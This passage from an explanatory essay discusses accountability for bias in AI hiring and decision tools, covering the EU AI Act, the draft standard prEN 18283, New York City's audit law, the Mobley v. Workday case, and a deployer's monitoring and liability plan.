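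A deployer can also legally become a provider, for instance by substantially modifying a high-risk system or by giving another system a high-risk purpose. The amended Article 25 requires the original provider to give the new one documentation, information about known weaknesses and access for testing. The original provider does not have this duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

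### The draft standard on bias

The Act leaves much of the technical detail to European standards. If a provider follows a standard that the EU has formally recognised, authorities presume that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* describes the draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, as still under development.

The German standards body DIN lists an English version of the draft, dated November 2026, in its entry *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026). The entry's summary names data bias and "system or model bias", which results from choices such as the design of the algorithm. The draft covers bias that neither the provider nor the deployer wants, judged by their own specification of the system. The summary doesn't mention staff behaviour, changed thresholds or feedback, although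 the full text may.

If bias is judged against the companies' own specification, they could write it so that a problem doesn't count as bias. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of these standards bodies, reports a wider objection from some commentators. They say the bodies must either settle questions of value themselves, arguably without the legitimacy to do so, or find a consensus among people with opposing interests. Consensus may be impossible while experts still disagree about how to detect and reduce bias.

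### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 focuses on a hiring tool's results instead of the stages of its development. An employer can use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor compares selection rates, or the share of candidates who score high, by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law doesn't require the tool to pass any test, and the audit doesn't have to cover age or disability.

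Applicants in New York can therefore see a measured gap, which the EU Act doesn't guarantee. But selection rates alone can't show whether the gap came from the vendor's data, the model or the employer's settings. The city also allows audits that pool several employers' data, and in the pymetrics study, pooling hid the gaps at individual positions.

Enforcement has been a weakness as well. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation, but also a December 2025 audit in which the state comptroller criticized the city's enforcement. Connecticut has taken a different approach and, since October 2026, has barred employers from citing their use of AI as a defense against discrimination claims.

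### Whether a vendor is liable: Mobley v. Workday

Workday supplies software that thousands of employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023, saying that employers using its platform had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Workday argued that US discrimination law covers employers and that Workday only sells software.

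In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed much of *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024) to proceed. She held that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. A vendor whose software only applied the employer's own criteria would not be liable on this basis. She found that Mobley had plausibly claimed that Workday's tools took part in the decisions by recommending some people and rejecting others.

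The judge tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs a tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. Employers who use the tool don't know this, so they haven't discriminated intentionally, and if the vendor can't be liable either, nobody is. She also wrote that employers can't escape liability by delegating hiring, so holding the vendor liable doesn't excuse the employer.

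The order did not find that Workday had discriminated, because at that stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, which concern practices that disadvantage a group regardless of intent.

In May 2025 she provisionally let people over 40 join the age claim, and that July she included applicants screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired, according to Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 she let claims under California law go ahead, along with a claim that the software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. Workday denies the allegations and says its technology considers only qualifications.

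The dispute is now about whether applicants can sue as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two motions that Workday filed on 10 November 2026. The company argues that each customer turns on and configures the challenged features, and that the customers' recruiters decide whom to reject. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

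Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because those outcomes are common everywhere. A better test would compare selection rates by age at the same employer before and after it enabled a feature. But the data that Workday handed over contain no ages, so the applicants' expert did not analyse age. Graduation dates on CVs might allow a rough estimate of applicants' ages.

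### A monitoring plan

A deployer that wants to avoid arguing over missing data has to start recording before anything goes wrong. For each case, it should log:

- the input as the system received it, and the score and recommendation
- the version of the model, the threshold and any system prompt
- what staff decided, and why they overrode a recommendation
- the eventual outcome, including any appeal
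- whether the case belonged to the random sample

The deployer should store group membership separately, with tighter access, and keep a dated list of changes to the model, settings, forms and staff guidance. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but investigating a slow change may require logs from a longer period.

| What to track in each group | How often | What triggers a new diagnosis |
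|---|---|---|
| Share of cases flagged | Monthly | The running total of excess gaps reaches its alarm level |
| Share of flags dismissed, at similar scores | Monthly | A significant difference between groups |
| Mix of cases | Monthly | A type that was rare in development becomes common |
| Successful appeals | Quarterly | One group wins noticeably more often |
| Error rates in the random sample | When the sample is large enough | The gap exceeds a limit set in advance |

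Any change to the model, its settings or its purpose should also trigger a test, even if every figure looks normal.

Error rates take the longest to check. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) covers how many cases an auditor needs from each group, including when the groups differ in size. Suppose the true false positive rates are 10% in group A and 15% in group B, and the insurer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By the usual formula, it needs about 680 honest claims from each group. If it has only 500 from group B, it needs about 1,400 from group A. If it has only 400 from group B, no number of claims from group A is quite enough.

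If the insurer can confirm 50 honest claims a month from group B, collecting even 500 will take ten months. Flag rates and dismissals give earlier warnings because the insurer can measure them without waiting for the true outcomes, but some of those warnings will be false. Testing five measures every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would produce about three false alarms a year, so the insurer should check the figures before changing the system.

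The plan also needs to name someone who can stop the system. That person should not run the department that depends on its output. British police chiefs, for example, restored a lower face-search threshold after forces complained about losing leads. The person should be able to suspend one use, such as phone claims, without shutting down the rest. Restarting should require a written reason and a new test. Staff also need a workable process to return to, or stopping the system will seem too disruptive even when it is justified.

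### When provider and deployer blame each other

Separating the layers could make it easier to avoid responsibility. The vendor can blame the employer's settings, and the employer can say it had no way to inspect the model. Workday's defence relies partly on its customers' control over the features and the final decisions.

Such claims are easier to check when both companies keep records of tests. Suppose a vendor and an employer run a new hiring tool on the employer's past applications before launch. At the vendor's default cut-off, the gap in selection rates is 3 points. The employer chooses a stricter cut-off, which widens the gap to 8 points in the same test. A year later, the gap in live use is 14 points. At the employer's cut-off, the original version would produce a gap of only 8 points on the current applicants, so the vendor's later updates are the likely source of the other 6.

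The 5 points that appeared with the stricter cut-off are harder to assign, because they required both the employer's choice and the vendor's unequal scores. But responsibility doesn't have to be divided, since both companies could be liable for the same rejection under the reasoning in the Workday order. The employer can restore the default cut-off at once, and the vendor can withdraw its update, before they agree on who pays.

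For this to work, the contract has to give the deployer notice of new versions, access to old ones for testing, and a right to suspend use without penalty. Small customers may lack the bargaining power to get these terms or the staff to use them. The provider is often better placed to find a problem, because it can compare many deployers, while each deployer sees only its own cases.

Companies also have a reason not to keep these records, because applicants could use them in court. In the Workday case, the missing age data is mainly a problem for the applicants, who have to show a disparity. Companies can agree by contract to presume that whichever of them failed to keep an agreed record caused the disparity. That would settle disputes between the companies, but rejected applicants aren't parties to the contract, so they would still depend on a law that requires the records.
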